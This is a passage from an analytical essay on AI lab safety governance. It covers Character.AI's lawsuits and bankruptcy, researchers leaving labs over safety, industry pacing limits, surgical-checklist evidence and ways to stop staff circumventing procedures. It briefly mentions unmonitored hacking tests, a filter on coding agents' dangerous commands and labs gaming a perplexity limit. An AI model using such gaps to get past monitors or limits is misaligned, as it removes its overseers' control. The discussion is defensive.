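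Garcia was suing the company, so her testimony is one side of the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in May 2025 a judge allowed the suit to proceed and held that releasing the product had "created a foreseeable risk of harm". At that stage the judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Google remained a defendant partly because Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on the underlying technology there. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle several such suits, so no trial established what the chatbots had caused.

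The concerns on record at Google were about bias and offensive replies. There is no public evidence that the company's reviewers foresaw teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and a version of Meena that passed tests for bias might still have had that effect. The reviewers' general caution still looks better in hindsight, and so does a Google spokesman's remark that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day.

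Character.AI, which had been laxer than Google, eventually adopted a restriction of its own, but only after families had sued and about three years after launch. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported the ban in October 2025, when the company faced a growing number of lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

### Bankruptcy and sale

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* repeated that explanation. The company's finances suggest that the operational problems alone would have bankrupted it. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million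 a month on computing power in 2025, but its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 it had cut its computing costs to about $7 million a month but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.ai considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the market punishes carelessness. A more careful company with the same computing bill and the same customers would also have run out of money. Lax employers lose staff too, and many Character.ai employees had already left because they doubted that the company would survive.

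Character.ai announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

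State attorneys general have opposed the sale because it would hand over users' conversations. They estimate that the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, but it can exclude only the children whose age it knows.

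The founders avoided most of this. They had returned to Google two years before the bankruptcy, in a deal worth more than 80 times the winning bid for the app. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a statement in which Shazeer called it a difficult decision and did not mention caution or safety. A researcher who is impatient with a lab's rules could reasonably conclude from Shazeer's career that leaving carries little personal risk.

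### Researchers who left to be more careful

People have also left labs they thought were too careless. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy. Dario Amodei later said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Shazeer left Google for a similar reason, although he wanted to release more and the Amodeis wanted to put more weight on safety.

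Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month to continue the same research. Others left the leading labs altogether. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, including inside the company. David Robinson left OpenAI that October, soon after it fired three safety researchers.

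A research scientist at Google DeepMind also resigned in 2026 because Google had signed a contract to supply AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By his account, he had spent months asking senior people to insist on such restrictions and had sent the chief executive a 25-page proposal.

Individual stories can't show which way most researchers move, because people who resign in protest say why publicly and people who leave for a higher salary usually don't. The best available figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through professional profiles. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* estimated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining.

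| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers moving to Anthropic for each one moving the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | not given |

Restrictions do not seem to reliably drive researchers away. While Anthropic was promising to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, it gained far more engineers from OpenAI than it lost to OpenAI. The departures from xAI, where former employees described little safety review, also support this conclusion.

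But the figures don't show that engineers moved because of Anthropic's rules. A small company that is hiring quickly will gain people from larger, established ones whatever its policies, and Anthropic's shares were also rising in value. The figures cover engineers in general, while a lab may depend on a few dozen people whose choices would hardly affect the averages. The figures also predate the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which weakened that promise to pause.

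Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists what leading researchers consider when choosing a lab: money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Two days after Shazeer announced the move to OpenAI, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so money could have motivated either move. A lab's strictness seems to be one consideration among several, and it attracts some researchers and repels others.

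### What a lab loses when cautious staff leave

A protest resignation may alert the public, as Kokotajlo's did, or strengthen a more careful lab. But it also leaves the original lab without someone who might have objected to its next bad decision.

Suppose a lab has 20 people who review safety tests, and eight of them would press an objection against a manager's wishes. The lab picks three at random for each review, so the chance that none of the three would press an objection is 19%. If four of the eight resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not press one, the chance rises to 49%, even though the written procedure is the same and every review still has three signatures.

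The lab may not notice the change. If it surveys its employees, they will probably report more confidence in its safety work than before, because the least confident have left. Delays will be shorter and meetings more pleasant. Senior people who leave also take with them the memory of why the lab adopted a rule, so their successors may see the rule as only an inconvenience.

Hiring can have the same effect without anyone intending it. People who object strongly to a lab's work seldom apply, and interviewers who are comfortable there may judge those who do a poor "culture fit". New employees then learn what is normal from colleagues who have chosen to stay. The effect is hard to prove because nobody has to screen for obedience. It is also hard to rule out, since a critic could respond to a study that found no bias in interviews by proposing a subtler one.

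A lab could check one part of the explanation by seeing whether employees who raised a serious safety objection were less likely than colleagues in similar jobs to still work there two years later. A large gap would show that the lab was losing objectors, but not whether they had resigned in frustration, been offered better jobs or lost the confidence of their managers. No major lab appears to publish this comparison.

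Staff who doubt the danger can also choose to leave. If Shazeer and De Freitas had stayed at Google, they would have kept pressing for a release, with the authority of having built the product. Their departure may have made Google's remaining staff more cautious on average, but it also led to the release of a chatbot that teenagers used.

### When attrition cancels out a safety rule

Suppose Lab A has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and Lab B, a laxer rival, has a 2% chance, for a total of about 3%. Lab A adopts a rule that cuts its risk by 20%, to 0.8%. In response, 5% of its key researchers move to Lab B. Whether the rule was worthwhile depends on how much those researchers increase Lab B's risk.

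| What happens at Lab B | Lab A's risk | Lab B's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A has no rule, and nobody moves | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| The newcomers fill jobs that equally good people would have taken | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| They raise its risk by 5% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| They raise its risk by 10% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| They raise its risk by 15% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The rule lowers total risk as long as the newcomers raise Lab B's risk by less than 10%. In general, that limit is 20% multiplied by Lab A's risk and divided by Lab B's. If the labs were equally dangerous to begin with, a 20% increase in Lab B's risk would cancel out the rule's benefit. If Lab B were four times as dangerous as Lab A, a 5% increase would be enough.

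So the number of people who leave matters less than how much they add to the rival. An ordinary engineer may add almost nothing, because the rival could have hired someone else, but a few researchers are much harder to replace. The scientist who left Google DeepMind had thought that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten of its stars might change its mind. Axios notes that one prominent departure can also lead to others.

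The Character.AI case could support either assumption. Two people left Google and started a new company, which is far more than a 5% addition to an existing one. But OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten weeks after Character.AI opened to the public. If the two had stayed at Google, people would still have been talking to capable chatbots by the end of 2022, though perhaps not to ones that posed as romantic partners. Their departure probably mattered a great deal for romantic chatbots, but much less for the technology as a whole.

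The example also assumes that the rule caused the departures. If half of those researchers would have left for more money anyway, only the other half count against the rule. The example leaves out researchers who would join Lab A because of the rule.

The worst outcome is that Lab A loses its researchers and then abandons the rule to keep up. Its risk returns to 1%, Lab B's stays at 2.1% or more, and the total is higher than if Lab A had never adopted the rule. Google's behaviour after the "code red" shows how this could happen, although it was reacting to ChatGPT rather than to its former employees.

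### The same limits for every lab

If Lab B had to follow the same rule, and it worked equally well there, the total would fall to 2.4%, and researchers could not escape the rule by changing employers. Adler made a similar point when he left OpenAI, saying that a lab that wants to be responsible is under pressure as long as others can cut corners to catch up. The *Pacing the Frontier* petition, launched in July 2026, showed that some staff at OpenAI also support a degree of collective restraint.

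On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. An impatient researcher would then gain no extra freedom by moving to another participating lab.

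Such an agreement needs a measure that works for every lab. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, unlike Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

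Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay under the limit while building a more dangerous system.

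American competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The proposal of 30 November could give future plaintiffs a better case because it calls for an actual agreement, and a signed deal would be much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than public statements that happen to agree.

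The objection has some merit. Companies that agree to delay better products can keep prices high and protect themselves from newcomers, and they could call almost any delay a safety measure. Labs could also try to keep their researchers by agreeing not to hire one another's, which would hold down salaries and make it harder to leave a careless employer. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies give up agreements not to approach one another's staff.

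Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help labs distinguish lower-risk cooperation, such as sharing test methods or near-miss reports, from agreements about when to release a product. It would help less with the proposed limits, which are meant to hold products back.

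A law could impose the limits without any agreement between competitors, and it could also cover companies that don't exist yet. Character.AI had not been founded when Google refused to release Meena, so a pact among the leading labs of 2020 would not have bound it. A law that applied only to the largest developers would not have covered it either, at least until it grew.

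## Why the surgical checklist saved lives in some hospitals and not in others

A law that bound every lab would stop researchers from escaping a safety rule by changing employers, but they could still follow the rule badly. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from surgery, where thousands of hospitals adopted the same short checklist within a few years and medical researchers counted the deaths. Far fewer patients died afterwards in some places, but the death rate barely changed in Ontario, where hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

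### Three pauses

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points in an operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens at each point.

The "sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthetist check the patient's identity, the operation, the marked site and any allergies. They also confirm that the blood oxygen monitor works and that they are ready for breathing problems or heavy bleeding. At this point the patient can usually still answer questions, and the team can still fetch missing equipment.

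The "time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, confirms the patient, site and procedure, and checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what might go wrong. This is the last chance to avoid operating on the wrong part of the body, and it also gets people talking. A surgeon quoted in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) remembered an anaesthetist who used to stay silent behind a raised screen for whole operations, which was harder once he had to speak at the start.

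At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has labelled any tissue samples and counted the needles, sponges and instruments, so that nothing is left inside the patient. The team then discusses equipment faults and the patient's recovery.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in 2007 and 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 adults who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 who had surgery afterwards, each until discharge or for 30 days. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

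Teams still skipped steps with the checklist in place. The researchers tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges, and the share of patients who received all six rose only from 34% to 57%. At one hospital it stayed at zero because nobody did the required airway assessment. Yet complications there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of its patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so better antibiotic timing may account for most of the gain.

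Another hospital was already completing all six measures for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might explain the drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

### Ontario's near-perfect compliance

In 2010 Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals before the checklist with 106,370 afterwards. Each hospital's two periods lasted three months, one ending three months before it introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after.

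Deaths within 30 days or before discharge fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on.

The checklist may still have saved some lives in Ontario. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small drop was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in the second period. But the study was large enough to rule out a benefit like the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths had almost halved.

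### Ticked boxes and spoken words

Ontario's compliance figure was the share of a hospital's operations in which the hospital reported using the checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. A hospital could therefore report 99% compliance even if its surgeons mumbled through half the items while somebody unpacked instruments.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought self-reports of 100% compliance were improbable (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). Toronto researchers, including Gagliardi, Straus and Urbach, later interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. They found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and that staff often recorded it as complete when it was not (*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety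 Checklists*, 2014).

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. The local checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the items, but the video showed that they completed 47%.

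| Checklist item | Operations in which the records show it | Operations in which the video shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Team members introduce themselves | 43 | 3 |
| Need for antibiotics | 31 | 5 |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 40 | 10 |
| Surgeon's concerns | 41 | 31 |
| Patient's identity, at the time out | 45 | 45 |

The teams were better at confirming facts than at holding the conversations the checklist was supposed to start. Half of the time outs lasted about 40 seconds or less. Staff recorded a sign out in 42 operations, but the video shows one in only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign outs did not happen at the proper time.

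The video results exaggerate the danger, because the researchers scored an item as missed if nobody said it aloud at the right moment. Teams did check the oxygen monitor without announcing it. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but usually too early to qualify as part of the sign out. Some of the items scored as missed were therefore done silently or at the wrong time, and the rest were token compliance. The nurse who ticked the boxes at the computer could not make a surgeon stop and talk.

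Other hospitals have found similar gaps. The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases, but the share they completed varied widely. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021) described an Adelaide hospital that raised its use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changes. They warned that a hospital relying only on paperwork audits may not know it has a safety problem.

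It is harder to show that fuller use of the checklist saves lives. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by about three-quarters among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but did not fall among the others. They point out that this comparison is unfair, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to complete the checklist.

### Other reasons for Ontario's result

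Ontario's patients had less to gain because their risk of dying was lower. About 61% of the procedures were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations. If a checklist prevents a fifth of deaths, it saves four patients per 1,000 when 2% would otherwise have died, but only 1.4 when 0.7% would have. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, an international study, found the greatest absolute benefit in emergency surgery in poorer countries, where more patients die. But low risk can't be the whole explanation, because more than 4% of Ontario's emergency patients died, and they showed no significant improvement either.

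Critics also thought that Urbach and colleagues had measured the results too soon, since a hospital may need years to change how its surgeons and nurses talk to each other. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer periods. The eight hospitals in the first study also improved almost at once, and researchers there counted results from the first week of use. Even if Ontario's hospitals needed more time, slow learning wouldn't explain why those eight didn't.

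The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other changes at the same hospitals could have caused some of the improvement. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but teams without an observer could still have known that someone was counting complications. At the four hospitals in rich countries, which most resembled Ontario's, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

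Selective publication can also make the checklist look more effective than it is. Complications fell significantly at six of Ontario's 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, when chance alone would produce about five significant changes. A researcher at one of the six might have been more likely to publish the result than a researcher at one of the three.

Some of the strongest criticism of the Ontario study came from the leaders of the Toronto part of the 2009 trial. In a commentary published by Longwoods, they wrote that the study's methods troubled them and that they feared the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist. Their experience makes their criticism worth considering, but they were also defending their own work.

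Superficial use and low-risk patients probably explain much of Ontario's result, and the first study's figures were probably too good to expect everywhere. How much each factor mattered is unknown, because nobody observed Ontario's teams during the months that Urbach and colleagues studied.

### South Carolina and Scotland

South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a voluntary twelve-step programme, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. By the end of 2013, 14 hospitals had completed it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports that their death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at 44 other hospitals in the state went from 3.50% to 3.71%. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals, the death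 rate at the 14 hospitals fell by 22% relative to the others.

Comparing the two groups improves on the earlier studies, because anything that affected the whole state should have affected both. Their death rates had also followed similar trends before the programme. But the hospitals decided for themselves whether to finish it. A hospital with energetic managers might have completed the twelve steps and also hired better nurses, and the study would have counted the nurses' effect as part of the programme's. Nearly all of the other 44 hospitals had also been involved, since 64 of the state's 65 surgical hospitals took part in at least one activity. The study therefore measured the value of completing the programme rather than of having a checklist.

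Scotland introduced the checklist in all its hospitals between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) covers 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved an operation. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. It hardly changed before 2008, fell fastest while hospitals were adopting the checklist, and ended about 37% below the level projected from the earlier trend. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement.

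That contrast makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but it does not separate the checklist's effect from those of other changes. The surgical part of the programme also aimed to prevent infections and blood clots, and better surgical techniques could have helped too. Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how well teams used the checklist, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. People who had helped develop the checklist took part in the research in both places.

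### What the successful programmes did differently

| Programme | Local adaptation | Leadership | Training | How anyone checked use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Changes to fit each hospital's routine | A local investigator, with the administration's support | Lectures, written material or direct guidance | Data on six safety measures, partly from observers |
| Ontario | Own version at 9 of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy | A government reporting requirement | A programme at 97 of 101 hospitals, but no compulsory team training | Hospitals' own completion figures |
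| South Carolina | A template developed with the hospitals | Teams in each hospital, with varying support from senior managers | Webinars, team training and coaching on site | Colleagues watching operations |
| Scotland | Minor variations by region and specialty | Local nurses or doctors, with regional leadership groups | Staff training and national meetings twice a year | Charts of each operating theatre's use, posted where staff could see them |

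The other programmes gave hospital staff more of the work than Ontario's did, and staff could change the checklist or the routine around it. In the 2009 study, for example, three hospitals started giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. This made it easier to give them on time, which a reminder alone could not have done. Compulsion alone does not explain Ontario's result, because Scotland also made the checklist compulsory. A lack of teaching materials does not explain it either, since almost every Ontario hospital had some kind of educational programme.

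Team training also differs from the phishing lessons that office workers closed within seconds, because a surgeon and a nurse who practise the time out together can each see how the other is supposed to behave. South Carolina's organisers also prepared for reluctant surgeons. All the local leaders who answered their questionnaire had told nurses or technicians to start the checklist if the surgeon didn't.

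Singer and colleagues found that support from senior managers most distinguished the South Carolina and North Carolina hospitals that reported the greatest improvement. On average, hospitals also did worst on this measure. Teams were more likely to complete at least 80% of the checklist when the surgeon seemed to believe in it, which supports Arnold's emphasis on buy-in. But the same observers judged the surgeon's attitude and recorded the completed items on the same form, so a well-run time out could have made the surgeon look committed.

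South Carolina's observers also recorded much lower compliance than Ontario's hospitals reported. In 207 operations at ten hospitals, teams completed all 12 items on the observers' form 13% of the time, and at least 80% of the items 47% of the time. A manager comparing these figures with Ontario's 98% would have copied the wrong programme. Low figures from honest observation are more useful because they show which items teams skip.

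Observation takes time, and the hospitals sent in far fewer forms than the organisers had asked for. Observers may also rate their colleagues generously, and people behave better when someone is watching. In Switzerland, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) tested a version in which peers observed the checklist being used and gave immediate feedback, so the team at least got something from being observed (*A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*).

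None of these studies changed one feature at a time. A hospital with committed managers probably also trains its staff and adapts the checklist, so the evidence supports combining these features but doesn't show which of them saved lives.

### From operating theatres to AI labs

An AI lab's log of completed safety reviews has the same weakness as Ontario's compliance figures. A lab could learn more by having someone sit in on a random sample of reviews and note whether anyone questioned the results, or whether the manager who wanted the launch did all the talking. Engineers could also adapt the review to their work, as the hospitals did, as long as they keep the parts that might delay a release.

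The surgical checklist takes a few minutes, and the operation almost always goes ahead. A release review can take weeks and make a lab miss a launch date, so a manager has far more reason to resist it than a surgeon has to resist the checklist. The hospital evidence applies better to quick, frequent checks, such as a second engineer reading a change to a chatbot's instructions, or a short discussion before staff restart a test that has set off an alarm.

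Surgeons also find out within days whether a patient has recovered, and hospitals perform enough operations to compare death rates. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 3,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The eight hospitals supplied slightly more. If one AI launch in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe and a review procedure halved that risk, a similar study comparing launches with and without the procedure would need about 47,000 in each group. A lab with 12 launches a year would take nearly 4,000 years to supply one group.

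The rarest failures in surgery are also hard to track. Ramsay and colleagues had no data on operations on the wrong part of the body, one of the errors the checklist is designed to prevent, and thought these errors were too rare to show a clear trend even across a whole country.

A lab can measure whether its reviewers find known faults, or how often they ask for changes, but it would have to assume that these figures track the danger. Such an assumption would have misled the hospitals in the 2009 study. At one hospital, complications fell by three-quarters, but anyone who looked only at the share of patients receiving all six safety measures would have concluded that nothing had changed. The researchers found the improvement because they could also count the patients who got infections. A lab has no equivalent count for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

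## Design choices that reduce circumvention

An AI lab has no count of the disasters it has prevented, so it has to compare procedures using its own smaller failures and evidence from other workplaces. The table lists five design choices that might stop staff and managers from circumventing a procedure. Labs have published measured results only for technical enforcement, and those results mainly cover the actions of coding agents.

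| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence from AI labs | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove rules that don't help | Workarounds and token compliance | None | A trial in supermarkets, case studies in construction |
| Make the safe path the default | One person skipping or forgetting a step | Tests of a filter on coding agents | Studies of office security |
| Separate safety judgements from launches | Deadline pressure, lenient readings of a rule | Some outside reviews, but no comparison | Auditing in other industries |
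| Let people stop work and report near misses | Carrying on after a warning | New rules, little used so far | Aviation |
| Build buy-in | Staff who see no point in the procedure | None | Aircraft carriers, nuclear plants, hospitals |

### Removing rules that do not help

In 2018 the safety researchers Rae, Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the 2018 paper's three explanations of how clutter builds up. A company may duplicate a check, so that workers answer the same question on two forms. It may apply a rule too widely, for example by making office staff follow a protocol written for field workers. Or it may specify a simple practice in so much detail that the practice becomes a bureaucratic chore.

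Clutter also lasts because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Companies add rules after accidents, but few events prompt them to remove any. Suppose a lab adds a five-minute step to its release process after each of six incidents a year and never removes one. After four years, the process has 24 more steps and takes two hours longer. Managers also take a personal risk when they delete a step, because colleagues will remember the deletion if something goes wrong but won't notice the time it saved.

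The best test of removing rules is *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017), which compared 30 Australian supermarkets in three groups of ten for about a year. The first group kept the company's safety procedures. The second dropped every procedure the law did not require. The third did the same, and its managers also attended three workshops on running safety themselves. Of the 20 stores that were free to drop the company's monthly pack of checklists and forms, 19 did so.

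Injuries that kept someone off work fell significantly only in the stores that held workshops. Removing the rules alone therefore did not measurably improve safety, though Oberg did not report that it made the stores more dangerous either. The freed time seems to have mattered less than what managers did with it. One store identified its box cutters as a hazard and got to try different knives. In another, large milk deliveries caused congestion and accidents that no checklist would have prevented, but head office refused to split the deliveries because the order was 30 crates short of the minimum.

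Ten stores per group is a small sample, and Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship. The stores with workshops might also have reported a smaller share of their injuries. Oberg saw no sign of this, but one complaint in the study was that the company's bonus system penalised people for incidents, which would give them a reason not to report them. Supermarket injuries and surgical deaths are also common enough to count, unlike an AI lab's worst failures.

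Logan Water, a utility in Queensland, now keeps its full safety procedures for new or complex projects, according to the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*. It uses lighter procedures for routine work by contractors it knows well, and the lightest only if the contractor has also shown that it manages safety maturely. It concluded that the "Stop Think Act Review" cards its workers filled in were a waste of time, but kept permits for some work. The organisations involved estimated that decluttering could save 20% of site supervision costs and 5% of the total cost of renewal projects. An AI lab could similarly require a full review for a new model or a new kind of tool access, and a short one for a routine repeat.

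Some bad procedures should be rewritten rather than deleted. Raheemy and colleagues held long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They distinguished activities that have little value in any form from useful ones that become clutter because they are excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard to use. A safety report that reviewers can't understand in the time they have is the second kind, so the lab should rewrite it. Raheemy and colleagues also warn that companies may cut too broadly and lose real protection, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet established that clutter causes serious injuries.

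A lab can test a review by planting known faults in a sample of the material and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch none of 20, the review probably catches fewer than one in seven such faults. This takes some staff time, but it gives the lab evidence about whether the review is pointless. Without such a test, a manager can call any check that delays a launch "clutter" and use a campaign against useless rules to remove useful ones. The lab could also measure progress by the number of forms deleted, which would reward staff for deleting short ones that nobody minded.

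### Making the safe path the default

Technical enforcement means that software blocks any change a second person hasn't approved. xAI promised this kind of control after an employee bypassed its review of Grok's instructions. This enforcement works even on people who are careless, hurried or sceptical of the danger.

Monitoring is also harder to skip if it starts automatically with every test and staff have to ask to turn it off. When staff must remember to turn it on, a test can go unmonitored without anyone deciding that it should, as apparently happened at OpenAI. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends designing the hazard out of the system where possible. For example, a test computer with no internet connection doesn't need a rule against agents going online, or someone on call to notice if they do.

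Enforcement can also drive people to more dangerous workarounds. In the study of "shadow security", office staff who could not get access in time borrowed colleagues' logins, which broke the access rule and made the record of who had done what unreliable. An enforced rule therefore needs a legitimate way to make an exception. The request should name the person responsible, the reason and exactly what the exception covers. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the exception should approve it, and it should be recorded in a log that the safety team can read and the requesting team can't edit.

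The exception should also expire. Suppose a lab grants ten exceptions a month. If they never expire, 120 are in force after a year, and few people will remember why. If each lasts a week, only two or three are in force at any time. An expiry date also ensures that the gap closes if everyone forgets about the exception, and a team that still needs it has to explain why. OpenAI's practice of leaving hacking tests unmonitored might have come up for discussion every few months if it had had an expiry date.

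The evidence from AI labs is encouraging but narrow. Anthropic's automated filter caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did, but those testers were inattentive and weren't trying to defeat the filter. An engineer who wants to bypass a control may have the skill and permissions to rewrite it, so changes to the control also need a second approval. No lab has published a comparison of how often its staff bypassed a rule before and after software began to enforce it.

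The main drawback of requiring a colleague's approval is delay, which can be dangerous. An engineer who finds at 3 a.m. that a chatbot is posting abuse should not have to wake a colleague before switching it off. A lab can give that engineer emergency access that works at once, alerts others and ends after an hour, with a review the next day. The lab should also let anyone pause the system, or otherwise make it safer, with fewer approvals than restarting it requires.

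Even when software requires a second person to click "approve", that person can do so without reading the change. Renewing exceptions can become a formality too. If a team has renewed the same one-week exception 12 times, the exception has become the real rule, and someone senior should either accept that openly or end it. A list of exceptions sorted by age would show such cases better than a total count.

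### Separating safety judgements from launches

Enforcement does little against an executive who can order the engineers to change the software. It also doesn't settle who decides whether a test result is good enough. If that person's bonus or promotion depends on the launch date, they have a reason to treat an ambiguous result as good enough, even if they believe the danger is real.

Chip design companies often give verification to a separate team, which may be larger than the design team, because a fault that reaches production can ruin the project. They reward the team's members for finding important faults. Some regulated manufacturers employ quality engineers who must approve every change. An AI lab could copy either arrangement, but the verifiers would have little independence if their head reported to the head of product. Rewarding testers for finding faults also encourages them to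 favor the number of findings over their importance, since ten trivial findings are easier to file than one serious one, so somebody else should grade the findings.

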